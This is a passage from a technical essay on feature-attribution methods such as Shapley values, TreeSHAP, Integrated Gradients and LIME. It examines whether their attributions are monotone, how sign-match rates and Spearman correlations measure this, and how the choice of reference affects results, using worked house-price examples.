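The same data show a drawback of the Shapley value. On 1 August 2008 the index stood at about 1,270 and expected volatility at 23%. By 21 November the index had fallen to 756 and volatility had reached 81%. To compare the two days, the Shapley calculation uses the model's price for an index of 1,270 with 81% volatility, a hybrid that never occurred in the data. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line between the two days, which stays closer to real market conditions. Chen and Gao prefer the Shapley value where demand monotonicity is crucial, but advise against it where the hybrids lie outside the training data, as in a financial crisis.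 That seems right to me, with the caveat that a network may not be monotone at such hybrids, in which case the Shapley guarantee doesn't hold there anyway.

### Conditional Shapley values can reverse the order

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional Shapley values fail demand monotonicity even for a linear model. Their example uses the model *f* = 100*x* + *y* and three equally likely records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

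The average prediction is 67.3. For the record (1, 0), learning that *y* = 0 raises the expected prediction to 100, because the only record with *y* = 0 also has *x* = 1. If we already know that *x* = 1, learning that *y* = 0 lowers the expected prediction from 100.5 to 100. The attribution of *y* is the average of the two changes:

$$\frac{(100 - 67.3) + (100 - 100.5)}{2} \approx +16.1$$

For the record (1, 1), learning that *y* = 1 lowers the expected prediction to 51, since one of the two records with *y* = 1 has *x* = 0. If we already know that *x* = 1, it raises the expected prediction from 100.5 to 101. The attribution is now

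$$\frac{(51 - 67.3) + (101 - 100.5)}{2} \approx -7.9$$

When *y* rises from 0 to 1, the prediction rises by 1, but the attribution of *y* falls by 24. The two features are negatively correlated, so a high *y* suggests a low *x*, and *x* affects the prediction far more than *y* does. Under the marginal approach, the attribution of *y* rises from −0.67 to +0.33, an increase of exactly 1, which matches the change in the prediction.

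The example uses a weight of 100, but the order reverses for any weight on *x* above 4. Sundararajan and Najmi found no significant failures of demand monotonicity in their study of diabetes patients, so the problem may be rarer in practice than the example suggests.

Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal approaches agree only when the features are independent. In that case, the conditional approach, like the marginal one, satisfies demand monotonicity.

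### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is a family of fast programs for models built from decision trees. The interventional version switches features between the explicand and real references. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that it doesn't have to go through every combination of features, because each path through a tree matters only for the few combinations that lead to its end. It still computes an exact Shapley value for each reference, so the guarantee applies.

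The path-dependent version approximates the conditional approach and needs no references. At each split in a tree, the program follows the explicand's branch if the feature is "present". If it is "absent", the program follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records in each. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that this implicitly treats the features used in the splits as independent of the others, which they usually aren't.

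Path-dependent TreeSHAP's attributions also depend on how the tree is built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that two trees can return the same prediction for every input and still get different attributions.

A small case shows what this does to monotonicity. Take ten records, four with (*x*, *y*) = (1, 0), four with (0, 1), and one each with (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two trees both compute 100*x* + *y*, but one splits on *x* at the top and the other on *y*. For an explicand with *x* = 1, raising *y* from 0 to 1 changes the attribution of *y* as follows:

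| Top split | Attribution at *y* = 0 | Attribution at *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | −0.35 | +0.65 |
| *y* | +14.5 | −14.5 |

When a tree splits on *y* first, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows the branch that matches the value of *y* and then averages over the records in that branch. Most records with *y* = 0 have *x* = 1, so the attribution to a low *y* includes some of the effect of a high *x*. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can therefore give non-monotone attributions even when the model is monotone. Random forests can have this problem because they consider only a random subset of features at each split, so some of their trees may well split on *y* first.

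### Slopes and LIME

*Gradient times input* multiplies a feature's value by the model's slope at the explicand. It fails demand monotonicity when the model's output levels off. For *f*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*), the attribution *x* exp(−*x*) falls from 0.37 at *x* = 1 to 0.15 at *x* = 3, while the output rises from 0.63 to 0.95. With a reference of zero, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole output to *x*, the only feature, so their attributions rise.

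Gradient times input does keep the sign relative to zero, since a positive value times a non-negative slope can't be negative.

LIME, another widely used method, makes many randomly altered copies of the explicand and fits a linear model to the predictions for them. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version for tables, which divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training records. For every copy, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature independently. It gives more weight to copies that share more bins with the explicand. The linear model's only inputs are whether each feature is in the explicand's bin.

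Their description implies a monotonicity result that they don't state. With enough copies, a feature's coefficient approaches the weighted average prediction when the feature is in the explicand's bin, minus the weighted average when it is in the other three bins. This follows because the bins are independent and the weights multiply feature by feature. For a monotone model, the average prediction can't fall from one bin to the next, so the coefficient can't fall either. This holds for ordinary least squares without feature selection, which is the case they analyse.

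The sign of the coefficient depends on the other bins. If the average predicted prices in the four bins of floor area are 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 800,000 dollars, the coefficient in the third bin is about −33,000 dollars. A house in that bin is larger than the median, but its floor area gets a negative coefficient because predicted prices in the fourth bin are so high. The coefficient also stays the same when the floor area changes within a bin.

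Other versions of LIME don't use bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg cite work showing that these versions give explanations close to the model's slope. The slope of 1 − exp(−*x*) falls from 0.37 at *x* = 1 to 0.05 at *x* = 3, so demand monotonicity fails again.

### Words in place of numbers

The Shapley proof also works for non-numerical features, as long as one value of the feature gives at least as high an output as another whatever the other features are. Chen and Guo use this to extend both kinds of monotonicity to words. They order words only partially. In financial text, for instance, they rank "strong" above "weak" but leave "strong" and "solid" unranked.

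In the FinBERT comparison of "strong" and "stable", Chen and Guo assumed that the model meets this condition. Another of their examples lets us check it directly. They asked a language model from Meta how likely it was that a short description referred to a technology company. The reference description was "The company is a leading marketplace", and the explicand added the words "AI" and "lending":

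| Added words | Probability of technology |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| AI | 0.82 |
| Lending | 0.05 |
| AI and lending | 0.56 |

Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. Adding "lending" lowers the probability by 0.19 without "AI" and by 0.26 with it. Each word's effect has the same direction in both contexts, so the signs of the Shapley attributions, 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending", are certain.

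Integrated Gradients is less suitable for text. It needs a continuous path from one word to another, so the words must first be converted to lists of numbers. Chen and Guo warn that this conversion may not preserve the order of the words.

### The methods compared

The table assumes a monotone model and exact calculations. For LIME, it assumes a very large number of altered copies.

| Method | Demand monotonicity | Sign monotonicity |
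|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, one fixed reference | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise Shapley value, reference chosen for each explicand | Only while the reference stays the same | Yes |
| Marginal Shapley value, including interventional TreeSHAP | Yes, with the same set of references | Certain only if the feature is at least as high as in every reference |
| Integrated Gradients | No, unless the feature's effect never shrinks as the feature rises | Yes |
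| Conditional Shapley value | No, unless the features are independent | No, with the same exception as for marginal values if the features are independent |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | No | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes, relative to zero |
| LIME with bins | Yes | Relative to the other bins |
| LIME without bins | No | Doesn't apply, since a slope involves no reference |

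## How do rank correlation and sign matching measure monotonicity?

The methods' guarantees assume a monotone model and exact calculations. In practice researchers may have neither, so they have to measure how monotone the attributions are. Xu and colleagues count how often an attribution has the expected sign, and they also calculate a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the attributions with the order of the feature's values or differences. They call both measures "monotonicity", although the two can disagree widely.

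### The Spearman correlation

To calculate a Spearman correlation for *n* pairs of houses, we sort the pairs by their difference in floor area and number them from 1 to *n*. We then sort them by the attribution of floor area and number them again. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (R_k - \bar R)(Q_k - \bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (R_k - \bar R)^2 \; \sum_k (Q_k - \bar Q)^2}}$$

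Here *R*ₖ is the rank of pair *k* by difference, *Q*ₖ is its rank by attribution, and the bars denote averages. The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When no values are equal, there is a shortcut that uses only the gap between the two ranks of each pair, *d*ₖ = *R*ₖ − *Q*ₖ:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two pairs that tie for third and fourth place both get 3.5. *DiffAuction* (2026), a paper on generated advertising images, treats ties the same way and uses ranks because they allow for nonlinear relationships.

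Rank correlation suits attributions because nobody knows in advance what shape the relationship between difference and attribution has. Suppose differences of 100, 200, 300 and 400 square feet get attributions of 5,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 60,000 dollars. The attributions always rise with the difference, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation, which uses the raw numbers, is only 0.82 because the points are far from a straight line.

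Ordinary methods compare every house with the same reference or collection of references, so the natural test is to rank the attribution against the feature's value. Pairwise Shapley values compare each house with its own reference, so the attribution has to be ranked against the difference between explicand and reference. For example, a house of 3,000 square feet gets a negative attribution for floor area if its reference has 3,100, and a house of 1,000 gets a positive one if its reference has 900. These attributions are in the wrong order when ranked against floor area, but in the right order when ranked against the difference.

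Xu and colleagues don't say which two quantities they ranked when they studied the effect of similarity. They probably used the difference, since they used it in their plots of pairwise attributions.

### The sign-match rate

The other measure starts from a ratio. For a pairwise attribution φ of feature *k*, with explicand *i* and reference *j*, Xu and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{\phi_k^{ij}}{x_k^i - x_k^j}$$

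The house in King County that was 430 square feet smaller than its reference had an attribution of −27,000 dollars for floor area, so the ratio is about 63 dollars per square foot. Its traffic noise level was two units lower than the reference's, which added 38,000 dollars to the predicted price, so the ratio is −19,000 dollars per unit of noise. Both ratios have the expected sign, positive for floor area and negative for noise. The sign-match rate is the share of pairs whose ratio has the expected sign.

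An ordinary method gives each house its own attribution, so the ratio needs two of them:

$$\frac{\phi_k^i - \phi_k^j}{x_k^i - x_k^j}$$

This is a harder test. In the earlier example of two toy houses with a shared reference, the area of the 2,100-square-foot house with grade 4 received an attribution 9,000 dollars lower than the area of the 2,000-square-foot house with grade 8. Dividing that difference by the extra 100 square feet gives −90 dollars per square foot, which has the wrong sign. If we compare the two houses directly, the extra 100 square feet get a pairwise attribution of 18,000 dollars, and the ratio is +180 dollars per square foot.

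The model is monotone, and both the pairwise and ordinary attributions are exact Shapley values. The pairwise ratio tests sign monotonicity, which exact single-reference Shapley values always satisfy for a monotone model. The ordinary ratio tests whether the larger of two houses gets the higher attribution even when their grades differ, which no method in the previous section guarantees. A higher sign-match rate for pairwise attributions therefore follows partly from how the two ratios are defined.

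For ordinary methods, the sign-match rate is close to a rank correlation, because it measures how often two houses rank in the same order by floor area and by attribution. *DiffAuction* calls a similar count "pairwise monotonicity" and gives ties half a point.

When the two houses have the same floor area, the ratio's denominator is zero, so Xu and colleagues count the pair as a match if the attribution, or the difference between the two attributions, is zero. Pairwise attributions always pass because they give zero to any feature with the same value in both houses. Ordinary attributions usually fail. For example, two toy houses of 2,000 square feet with grades 8 and 4 get area attributions of 84,000 and 60,000 dollars.

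A feature can also differ between the two houses and still get an attribution of zero. A random forest's predictions change in steps, so five extra square feet may not change the predicted price. Xu and colleagues require a ratio strictly above zero for features that raise the price, so they count this case as a mismatch, although sign monotonicity allows it.

### Four pairs from a monotone model

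In the model *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, *b* is always positive, so the output rises with *a*. In each of four pairs, the explicand and the reference differ only in *a*, so the attribution of *a* is the whole difference between their predictions, which is *b* times the difference in *a*.

| Pair | *b* | Difference in *a* | Attribution of *a* | Rank of difference | Rank of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
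| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All four attributions are positive, as they should be, so the sign-match rate is 100%. The squared gaps between the ranks are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6, and the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

The sign-match rate compares each attribution with zero, while the Spearman correlation compares the pairs with one another. Pair 1 has the smallest difference in *a*, but each unit of *a* has five times the effect it has in the other pairs, so its attribution ranks third. Among the three pairs with *b* = 1, the correlation is 1. A low Spearman correlation can therefore result from a feature's effect varying between pairs, even when nothing is wrong with the model or the attributions.

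Now add the same four pairs in reverse, with each reference as the explicand and each explicand as the reference. All the differences and attributions change sign. The sign-match rate stays at 100%, but the Spearman correlation rises to

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.86$$

The reversed pairs have negative differences and negative attributions, so they take the bottom four ranks in both orders, and the original pairs take the top four. Within each half, the two orders disagree as much as before. But most comparisons that involve the reversed pairs are now between a negative and a positive number, and the two orders always agree on those.

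This effect doesn't disappear in large samples. If every sign matches and half the differences are negative, the Spearman correlation is approximately

$$0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

where ρ-within is the average of the correlations among the positive and among the negative differences. Attributions in completely random order within each half would score 0.75, and even attributions in exactly the wrong order would score 0.5. If 90% of the differences were positive, the random order would score only 0.27. Two groups of pairs can therefore have very different Spearman correlations just because references are more often smaller than the explicand in one group.

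This problem is easy to fix for pairwise attributions. Reversing a pair only flips the signs, so we can orient every pair to make the difference positive before calculating the correlation. The original four pairs are already oriented this way, so 0.4 is the more informative figure. The sign-match rate separately measures how often the signs agree.

### Small samples, ties and narrow ranges

To study similarity, researchers have to group the pairs from least to most similar and calculate a correlation for each feature in each group. Some groups may contain few pairs, and a high correlation can then arise by chance. Four pairs can be ranked in 24 orders, 4 of which give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated quantities would reach 0.8 one time in six. They would reach 0.4 in 9 of the 24 orders.

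For unrelated quantities without ties, the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation is 1/√(*n* − 1). If 500 pairs were divided evenly into ten groups, each group would have 50 pairs, and its correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation is smaller when the true correlation is high, but real groups are rarely equal in size, and very similar pairs may be scarce.

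Matched features inflate both measures. Their difference and attribution are both zero, so they tie in both rankings and their signs always match. Adding four matched pairs to the original four raises the Spearman correlation from 0.4 to 0.92, and adding eight to the set that includes the reversed pairs raises it from 0.86 to 0.98. If 80 of 100 pairs have the same traffic noise, the sign-match rate would be about 90% even if the signs in the other 20 matched only by chance.

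Similar houses have more matched features, so both scores can rise with similarity even if the attributions of the features that differ are no better. The scores should be computed without matched features, and the number left out should be reported.

If every pair in a group is matched, the Spearman correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the Pearson correlation in a related test is likewise defined only if both quantities vary. A program might leave such a group blank or fill in a number, and readers of a chart need to know which.

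Similar pairs also have a narrow range of differences, which gives estimation error more influence. Suppose a square foot is always worth $100 and the estimated attributions have a random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the differences in floor area have a standard deviation of 500 square feet, the Spearman correlation is about 0.98, and 94% of the signs match. With a standard deviation of 50 square feet, the correlation drops to about 0.43, and only 65% of the signs match. (This assumes that the differences and the errors are normally distributed around zero.)

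So a fixed amount of noise would make attributions look less monotone as the houses become more alike. But KernelSHAP's sampling error probably also shrinks when two houses are similar in every feature, because switching those features then changes the prediction less. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

A narrow range of differences can lower the rank correlation even without noise. In the model *f* = *ab*, let the differences in *a* be 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with *b* fixed at 3, 2 and 1. The attributions are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.2. Every sign matches, but the Spearman correlation is −1 because the differences are so close together that *b* determines the order of the attributions.

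Confidence intervals would show how much of a pattern could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues give neither intervals nor the number of pairs used for each Spearman correlation in their test of similarity. Treating all the pairs as independent would make the intervals too narrow, because a pair and its reverse contain only one measurement, and one house may serve as the reference for many others. Resampling houses instead of pairs would be safer.

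### A different score called monotonicity

Much of the literature uses "monotonicity" for something else. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed a score of that name which is also a Spearman correlation. It compares the features of a single input with one another. Their starting point is that a feature is important if the prediction would be very uncertain without knowing its value. For each feature *i* of an input *x\**, they calculate an expected error,

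$$e_i = \int \ell\bigl(f(x^*),\, f_i(x_i)\bigr)\, p(x_i)\, dx_i$$

where *f*ᵢ is the model with every feature except *i* fixed at its value in *x\**, *p* is the distribution of the unknown value, and ℓ measures the error. The score is the Spearman correlation between these errors and the absolute values of the attributions.

They tried it on a function of six features that each lie between 0 and 1:

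$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0 + x_1} - x_3 \sin(x_2) + x_2$$

The last two features, *x*₄ and *x*₅, have no effect. At the input (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), the slope of the function scored 0.99, gradient times input 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.59 and random attributions 0.12. We can retrace the result for Integrated Gradients, using squared error, a reference of zero and unknown values drawn evenly from 0 to 1:

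| Feature | Expected error if unknown | Absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| *x*₁ | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| *x*₂ | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| *x*₃ | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| *x*₄ and *x*₅ | 0 | 0 |

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that Integrated Gradients wrongly ranks *x*₀ below *x*₂ and *x*₃, since the prediction depends so heavily on *x*₀. But the Integrated Gradients column measures how far each feature's value moves the prediction from the reference's, while the other column measures how hard it is to predict without knowing the feature. The value of *x*₀ is 0.24, not far from the reference of zero, so it can't have moved the prediction much. Similarly, a house with the same floor area as the reference gets zero attribution for floor area, however hard it would be to price the house without knowing its size. An attribution that is correct for its reference can therefore get a low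 monotonicity score.

Ties also change this score a lot. The two features with no effect tie at the bottom of both columns, and without them Integrated Gradients would score −0.4 instead of 0.59.

The score also ignores signs because it uses absolute values, so it doesn't measure whether attributions rise with a feature. An explanation that attributed an 84,000 dollar decrease in price to extra floor area would get the same score as one that attributed an 84,000 dollar increase to it.

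The two uses are easy to confuse, especially since *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) applied this score to models of house prices. When the expected errors covered the whole range of inputs, SHAP scored 0.37 on average for a tree-based model (reported interval 0.07 to 0.64) and 0.81 for a neural network (0.69 to 0.87). These figures describe how well SHAP ranked the features within each house, not whether the attribution of floor area rose from house to house.

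*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, scores attributions by how they rank the pixels within an image. On images of handwritten digits, the score of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.118 with a reference of zeros to 0.264 with a generated counterfactual image as the reference. This increase could similarly be mistaken for evidence that a better-matched reference makes attributions more monotone.

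"Monotonicity" is also the name of a test that Vijay Arya and colleagues proposed in 2019. The test adds features to an empty input in order of importance and checks whether the prediction keeps rising. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the properties of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues call this test "monotonic-increase" and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's score "Spearman monotonicity". They complain that papers in this field often use one term for different quantities.

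*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evaluation methods from 362 publications into 41 groups, none of which is called monotonicity. It mentions monotone behaviour as an optional check on tests that remove or add features in order of importance, which is Arya's sense of monotonicity. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, includes both scores, as "Monotonicity Correlation" and "Monotonicity". *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) also uses "Monotonicity Correlation" and gives an interval for each comparison between methods. One difference in this score, measured on 1,480 cases, was −0.038, with an interval from −0.048 to −0.028.

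*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives a definition that is closer to demand monotonicity because it compares two inputs. If the second input is at least as high as the first in every feature, replacing a feature with its baseline value must lower the model's output by at least as much for the second input as for the first. However, this definition allows all the features to increase at once, whereas demand monotonicity changes only one.

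## What should a more similar reference change in theory?

Xu and colleagues expect a similar reference to help because it produces fewer off-manifold hybrids and shares more features with the explicand. They don't work out how this should affect the sign-match rate or the Spearman correlation, but we can derive predictions from the Shapley formula. The predictions below have that theoretical basis rather than an empirical one, and not all of them favour similar references.

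### A monotone model has no wrong signs to correct

If a model is monotone in floor area everywhere, exact pairwise Shapley values never give floor area the wrong sign. They average the changes in prediction from switching floor area from the reference's value to the explicand's, and each switch moves the prediction in the right direction or not at all. This holds however different the two houses are, so a more similar reference can't improve the signs.

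If signs match more often among similar pairs, then, there must be another cause. Signs may fail to match because the model predicts a lower price for a larger area at some hybrids, or because KernelSHAP's estimates are off. The model may also be flat, so that the attribution is zero, which the strict test of Xu and colleagues counts as a mismatch. Matched features also raise the rate, but only because the test counts them as matches. Flat regions usually make similar pairs match less often, since a small difference is more likely to fall entirely inside one. A gain is therefore more likely to be due to non-monotone regions or estimation error.

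Non-monotone regions among the hybrids can matter a great deal, because most of the calculation takes place there. In a random order of *n* features, floor area comes first with probability 1/*n* and last with the same probability. The switch starts or ends at one of the two real houses only in those two cases. If the houses differ in 20 features, 90% of the weight falls on switches between two hybrids. That share drops to 60% if they differ in five features and to zero if they differ in two.

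### Hybrids far from the data

Consider the model

$$f(a, b) = a + b - 4\max(0,\ a - b - 1)$$

and suppose that *a* and *b* are nearly equal throughout the training data, as rescaled measures of floor area and number of rooms might be. The last term is zero unless *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1. On any input that resembles the data, the model therefore just adds the two features, and its output rises with both. Raising *a* lowers the output only where *a* is already far above *b*.

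The table explains the input (4, 4) against a distant reference and a close one:

| | Reference (1, 1) | Reference (3.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference | 2 | 7 |
| Hybrid with the explicand's *a* | *f*(4, 1) = 5 − 8 = −3 | *f*(4, 3.5) = 7.5 |
| Hybrid with the explicand's *b* | *f*(1, 4) = 5 | *f*(3.5, 4) = 7.5 |
| Output at the explicand | 8 | 8 |
| Change when *a* switches first | −5 | +0.5 |
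| Change when *a* switches second | +3 | +0.5 |
| Attribution of *a* | −1 | +0.5 |
| Attribution of *b* | +7 | +0.5 |

The wrong sign comes entirely from the hybrid (4, 1), which looks like nothing in the data.

For a reference at (4 − *d*, 4 − *d*), the attribution of *a* equals *d* when *d* is at most 1, and 2 − *d* after that. It therefore peaks at 1, returns to zero at *d* = 2 and is negative beyond that. As *d* increases, the Spearman correlation should fall before the sign-match rate does, because between *d* = 1 and *d* = 2 the attribution shrinks as the difference grows but still has the right sign.

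Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true relationship on all realistic data, with no error in training or testing, and still have very different Shapley values. If the true relationship were *a* + *b*, the correct attribution of *a* against (1, 1) would be 3.

Real models behave differently at such inputs depending on their type. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests on 200 points with two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. Where there was data, the forests' predictions depended mainly on that feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, their predictions depended on both. A tree has no training points there, so it predicts from a leaf whose points may come from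 either end of the data.

A rough calculation suggests that this usually dilutes credit rather than reversing it. Suppose the output is 1 at the top end of the data and 0 at the bottom, and 70% of the trees follow the relevant feature in the empty corners. A pair from opposite ends then gives 0.7 to the relevant feature and 0.3 to the irrelevant one. The result is worse if correlated features have opposite effects. If the true function is 2*a* − *b*, which is also 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and 70% of the trees follow *a*, then *b* again gets +0.3, although its true contribution is −1. The number of bedrooms could be such a feature if extra bedrooms lower the price of a small house at a fixed floor area.

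Neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. If the explicand and reference were far apart, the sign of an attribution could therefore depend on which network someone trained.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often hybrids make an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector classified every record correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give those first five features the five largest attributions. Marginal Shapley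 values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Mixing an ordinary record of zeros with an ordinary record of ones produces an outlier, so the calculation included many artificial outliers.

A close reference should avoid most of this. The ordinary record nearest to an outlier has the same hidden value, so the two differ noticeably only in the five odd features, which would get nearly all the attribution.

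### Is it wrong to use off-manifold inputs?

Frye and colleagues regard the problem as garbage in, garbage out. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many pixels are black. If black pixels replace the missing ones, the explanation of a dog picture will partly reflect this tendency. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) raises the same objection to SHAP, among other methods, and proposes permutations that stay closer to the data.

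Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal approach. They argue that the thing to explain is the model, a technical system whose inputs cause its output. We can set those inputs to any values and observe the output, however floor area and bathrooms are related in the world. In their experiments, marginal Shapley values came closer to the known contributions than conditional ones did. But all their models were linear, and a linear model behaves the same way far from the data as near it. Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling features does no harm in linear models either. The experiments therefore support the complaint that conditional attributions credit the wrong features, but they can't show that off-manifold inputs are harmless in a forest or a neural network.

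In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the largest attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal attributions than with the conditional ones, so the marginal approach would serve a rejected applicant better. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional attributions identified more of those 40 genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

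Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops the conditional approach but calls the choice between the two approaches "not a settled matter", since they estimate different quantities. Users may not share the critics' worries. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the variant that analysts found clearest draws every missing feature independently, which makes off-manifold inputs more common.

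The attribution of −1 is correct and useful for someone auditing the model *f*, because the output does fall from 2 to −3 when *a* rises from 1 to 4 and *b* stays at 1. It is misleading for someone who wants to know how *a* affects realistic cases, because *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 will never occur together. Sarpong and Commey add that dependence on the reference is not a failure, provided researchers state which reference they used.

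The disagreement matters less when the reference is close, since both sides could accept the attribution of +0.5. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) propose giving nearby references more weight in the marginal average. They argue that this keeps the properties of marginal Shapley values and, if the neighbourhood is small enough, keeps the hybrids near the data.

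The more strongly the features depend on each other, the smaller the difference between explicand and reference must be to keep their hybrids realistic. If a dataset lists floor area in both square feet and square metres, every hybrid of two houses of different sizes is impossible, however similar the houses are. Xu and colleagues advise model builders to drop such duplicates before training.

### Close pairs and local slopes

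As the explicand and the reference move together, the attribution of a feature in a smooth model approaches the model's slope multiplied by the difference in the feature. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that a Shapley attribution consists of the feature's own terms in a Taylor expansion, plus an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands the Shapley value around the reference in a similar way. Up to second order, with δ for the differences between explicand and reference and the derivatives taken at the reference,

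$$\phi_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term has a single δ, so the others vanish faster as the differences shrink.

In the toy model of house prices, the slope for area is 180 dollars per square foot at the reference of 1,600 square feet and grade 6. For an explicand with 400 more square feet and a grade two higher, the attribution to area is 84,000 dollars, of which 72,000 comes from the slope and 12,000 from half the interaction. If both differences are a tenth as large, the slope contributes 7,200 dollars and half the interaction contributes only 120.

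This makes a single attribution easier to interpret, but the Spearman correlation still suffers if a feature's effect varies between pairs. Suppose a square foot is worth 100 dollars in one neighbourhood and 400 in another, and each pair comes from within one neighbourhood:

| Value of a square foot | Extra area | Attribution of area | Rank of extra area | Rank of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
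| 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 | 4 | 2 |

All the signs match, but the Spearman correlation is exactly zero. Dividing all the differences by ten also divides the attributions by ten, so the ranks and the correlation stay the same. Once pairs are close enough for the slope to dominate, bringing them all closer in equal proportion does not change the correlation.

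Similarity can even lower the correlation. In the toy model, the attribution per extra square foot is 30 dollars times the average grade of the two houses. Suppose half the houses have grade 4 and half have grade 10. Pairs with the same grade then get either 120 or 300 dollars per square foot. Half of the random pairs combine the two grades and get 210 dollars, and the rest get 120 or 300. The standard deviation is 90 dollars for the matched pairs and 64 for the random ones, so variation in the value of a square foot disturbs the ranking more when the grades match. In the King County data, these rates were about as spread out for similar pairs as for random ones.

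If a study finds higher correlations among similar pairs, the reason may be that those pairs involve different houses than the dissimilar pairs do. An ordinary suburban house has far more close matches than a lakeside mansion, so the most similar pairs may come mostly from suburbs where a square foot is worth about the same in every house. Their correlation would then be high even if closer references had not improved any attribution. To rule this out, researchers would have to explain the same houses against both close and distant references.

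### When a closer reference does harm

A decision tree returns the same prediction for every input that reaches the same leaf, so its output changes in steps. The simplest model of this kind is floor(*a*), which rounds *a* down to a whole number. If the explicand is 4.6 and the reference is 4.3, the model outputs 4 for both, so the attribution is zero and a strict sign test counts it as a mismatch. If the reference is 3.8, which is more distant, its output is 3, so the attribution is 1 and the test counts a match.

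If pairs fall at random positions, a difference smaller than 1 crosses a step with probability equal to that difference. The strict sign-match rate is therefore 30% for differences of 0.3 and 100% for differences of 1 or more. The model is monotone throughout, and even the average attribution is right at a difference of 0.3, because 30% of the pairs get 1 and the rest get 0, which averages to 0.3.

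A forest averages many trees whose steps are in different places, so exact zeros are rarer. If 100 trees each had steps one unit apart, at independent random positions, a difference of 0.3 would almost certainly cross at least one step, but about 37% of pairs with a difference of 0.01 would still get zero. The house-price forest of Xu and colleagues has 100 trees with at least 15 training samples in every leaf. In that forest, exact zeros are most likely for very small differences and for features that the trees rarely split on.

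Noise also matters more when differences are small, and it can come from the model as well as from the estimates. A forest fits some of the random variation in its training prices, which leaves bumps in its predictions. If a square foot is worth 100 dollars, an extra 20 square feet adds 2,000 dollars, so a bump of about 3,000 dollars can reverse the sign of the attribution.

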